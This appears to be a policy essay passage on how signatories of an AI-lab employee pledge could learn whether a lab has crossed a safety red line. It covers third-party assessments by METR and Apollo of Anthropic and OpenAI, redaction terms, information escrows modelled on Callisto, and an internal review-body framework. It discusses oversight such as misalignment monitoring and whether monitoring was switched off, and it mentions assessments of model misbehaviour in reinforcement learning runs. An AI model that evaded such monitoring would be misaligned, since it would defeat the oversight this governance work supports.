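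Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

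That last doubt makes a reassuring verdict much weaker evidence. Suppose a signatory thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The assessor finds "low" in 90% of cases where the risk is low, but also in 60% of cases where it is high. After hearing "low", she should reduce her estimate only to about 14%. If the assessor found "low" in just 10% of high-risk cases, her estimate should fall to about 3%.

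The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version would have given too much reassurance to an employee who had pledged to act over a missing monitoring system. The reviewers could warn her, but she would have had to take their word for it.

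In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came closer to a yes or no. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If the invented pledge's level X were that threshold, signatories would have learned 113 days after 15 July that the lab might have passed it. They might have disagreed about whether "plausible" was enough to trigger the pledge.

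### Whether an assessor could answer a pledge's question

The signatories could ask the assessor, "Since your last report, has the lab trained a model past level X without safeguard Y?"

The assessor couldn't answer a signatory privately. Under METR's confidentiality rules, as of February 2026, staff should not comment on labs from non-public information. They should also avoid confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something, because that helps people work out what it does have. A signatory who asked a METR employee privately should therefore get no answer, whether the true answer was yes or no.

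The answer would have to appear in a published report. The lab and the assessor would need to agree on the question beforehand, and the assessor would have to answer it every time. If assessors answered only when the answer was favorable, any missing answer would leave people guessing what it meant, as happened with warrant canaries.

Under Anthropic's terms, a bare "yes" seems publishable because it reveals nothing about customers, legal advice or a model's architecture. If Anthropic redacted the answer, METR could disclose the redaction and call it unjustified, which would give readers good reason to suspect a "yes".

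In practice the terms may be looser than the announcement suggests. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, which are what a pledge needs. But signatories deciding whether to give up their pay would have seen those conclusions without most of that evidence.

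Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce couldn't publish a finding about a model in training, because such a model is normally still internal. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few directors might know that the red line had been crossed while none of the signatories did.

Apollo Research has more freedom to report what it learns. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use. If an engineer tells a team member that monitoring was off for a week, the terms that Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitoring logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, which would be a useful signal,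 although OpenAI might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI is probably the best match. It covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and includes the monitoring records. But it covers only that run, so METR could truthfully report no problems there even if the red line was crossed in another.

METR and OpenAI have already tried something like a list of yes-or-no questions. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 included an "assurance checklist" of points on which it wanted assurances from OpenAI. Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation online, said that the published version left out some of the checklist's details and specific language, but that the redactions hadn't changed the evaluation's conclusions or tone. Such redactions would be a serious problem for a pledge, because signatories can't interpret a "no"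 without knowing the exact question.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors should verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A pledge could use one of those claims as its red line. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't currently make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the science behind such claims is very new. Her objection applies more to "the model is safe" than to "monitoring covered every machine in this run". An assessor with the logs could check the second claim in an afternoon, so signatories who want a clear answer should choose a red line like it.

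### Sealed reports that open together

An escrow doesn't need the lab's cooperation. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed it in a 2012 law review article, *Information Escrows*, for people who have something important to report but don't want to be first. For instance, an employee could give an intermediary a harassment complaint to forward only if someone else accused the same person.

For the invented pledge, an employee's report would contain her name, proof of where she works and the condition that she thinks the lab has met. With a threshold of three, it might work like this:

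1. On 3 March, Hannah reports that the lab trained a model past level X without safeguard Y. The escrow keeps her report sealed.
2. On 10 March, an engineer who looks after the monitoring system reports the same thing. Neither of them learns about the other.
3. On 2 April, a third insider reports it. The escrow opens the reports, checks that all three concern the same training run, and notifies all 300 signatories that three verified employees have reported a crossing.

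The signatories learn that Hannah isn't alone, which a message from her couldn't have shown them, but they don't learn the test score or the employees' names. Because the notice goes to everyone through one channel, it also comes fairly close to common knowledge. But if the third insider never reports, the first two reports stay sealed, and each of those two insiders may go on thinking that nobody else is worried.

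A higher threshold therefore misses more crossings. The table assumes a compartment of 20 people in which every signatory recognises and reports the crossing.

| Reports needed | Chance of enough if 10% of staff have signed | Chance of enough if 2% have signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 6% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.7% |

In return, the threshold protects signatories from mistakes. Suppose the lab hasn't crossed the line, but each of the 20 people has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting that it has. The chance of a false alarm is 33% with a threshold of one and 0.7% with a threshold of three. This assumes people make mistakes independently. If all 20 have read the same misleading test result, three reports may provide little more evidence than one.

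Organisers could improve the odds by accepting reports from any employee, not just signatories. If each of the 20 people had a 15% chance of reporting a real crossing, at least three reports would arrive about 60% of the time.

The escrow could also open once it had separate reports that training continued, that the model had passed level X, and that safeguard Y was missing, so no single person would have to know all three facts behind the red line. With 20 people in each of three compartments and 10% of staff signed up, the chance of having a signatory in all three would be 68%. However, each fact would then depend on one person's report.

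### What Callisto's experience suggests

Callisto, an American non-profit, has held reports of sexual assault in escrow since 2015, starting on university campuses. A student could save a dated account of an assault and choose to have Callisto release it only if another student named the same attacker. By Callisto's own figures, about 15% of people who used this option found a match.

That is encouraging, since many of those people would probably never have learned about each other without the system. It also means that most of the reports stayed sealed. The figure doesn't show how many people came forward because of the system, since those who used it may already have been more willing to report.

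In a 2018 paper, Anjana Rajan, Lucy Qin and colleagues described a later design for Callisto that encrypts each entry so that not even Callisto can read it before a match. In this version, a lawyer contacts the people involved after a match and explains their options, and they decide what to do. A pledge could also use a lawyer to check that Hannah and the others mean the same training run, and to screen out reports from managers trying to discredit the pledge with a false alarm.

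Unlike Hannah, Callisto's users are generally free to tell a friend what happened to them. Her report contains her employer's secrets, and her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to give them even to an escrow. Having a lawyer run the escrow should help, but the trade-secret immunity for telling a lawyer may not apply if crossing the red line was legal.

The lab could also argue that the notice to signatories is a coded leak, even if it reads only "Three employees have reported a crossing" and contains no test score. It could argue the same if Hannah announced that she considered her condition met. The lab might sue and demand the escrow's records. Encryption could keep it from reading unmatched reports, but the lawyer would have read the matched ones, and a court might not treat them as privileged once the lawyer had shared their substance with 300 people. Only the government could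 run an escrow for classified facts. No court appears to have ruled on an escrow of this kind at an AI lab.

The safest version would forward matched reports to California's attorney general as protected whistleblower reports, and tell signatories only that it had forwarded something. Signatories would learn less, but the employees who reported would have stronger legal protection.

### Telling everyone who works there

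If a lab sends its whole staff a document saying that the red line was crossed, employees can discuss it with each other without leaking anything, because they all received it. They might still need to be careful about talking to outsiders.

Alexander Turner designed a system of this kind at Google DeepMind in March 2026, while he was trying to stop the Pentagon deal. Under his 25-page framework, the chief scientist would have appointed seven senior employees to a review body that checked military contracts against two standards. One required human control over each use of force, and the other ruled out using AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation.

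The body could only advise, and would do so privately. But if management overruled it, a yearly report would tell all of the company's AI employees. Management also couldn't abolish the body quietly, because it would first have to give notice and disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance.

A pledge could take effect when the yearly report lists a case of management overruling the body. Signatories wouldn't need to see the contract, since people who had seen it would already have objected. Management would also know that every employee would hear about the disagreement, which might make it more reluctant to overrule the body.

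The main weakness is delay. If the report came out every January, staff wouldn't learn of a February overruling until 11 months later. Turner let the body hold up a contract for at most ten days, so the army might have been using the model for most of a year by then. A notice within a week of each overruling would suit a pledge much better.

Management could also avoid having to overrule the body. The chief scientist might appoint agreeable people, or executives might learn what the body planned to advise and persuade it to soften the advice. Two of the seven seats would go to Google's cloud business, which sells the contracts. For classified work, members would need clearance to see what they were judging.

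Google never adopted the framework. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment. He has since published a version that any AI company could use. OpenAI could adapt the idea fairly easily, because it already has a Safety Advisory Group whose advice its leaders can reject. It would only have to tell staff whenever its leaders rejected that advice or made a decision without asking for it.

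Anthropic's internal risk reports, and the summaries that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets staff request, already provide some of this information. But neither company appears to promise that it will promptly tell its whole staff when it breaks its own framework, and Anthropic can wait until its next risk report to disclose departures from its safeguards.

Internal readers can learn more than the public does. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version used less confident wording. It put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A signatory among the 200 or more employees who get the full text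 could probably have seen the less confident wording in August, nearly three months before METR's findings made it public.
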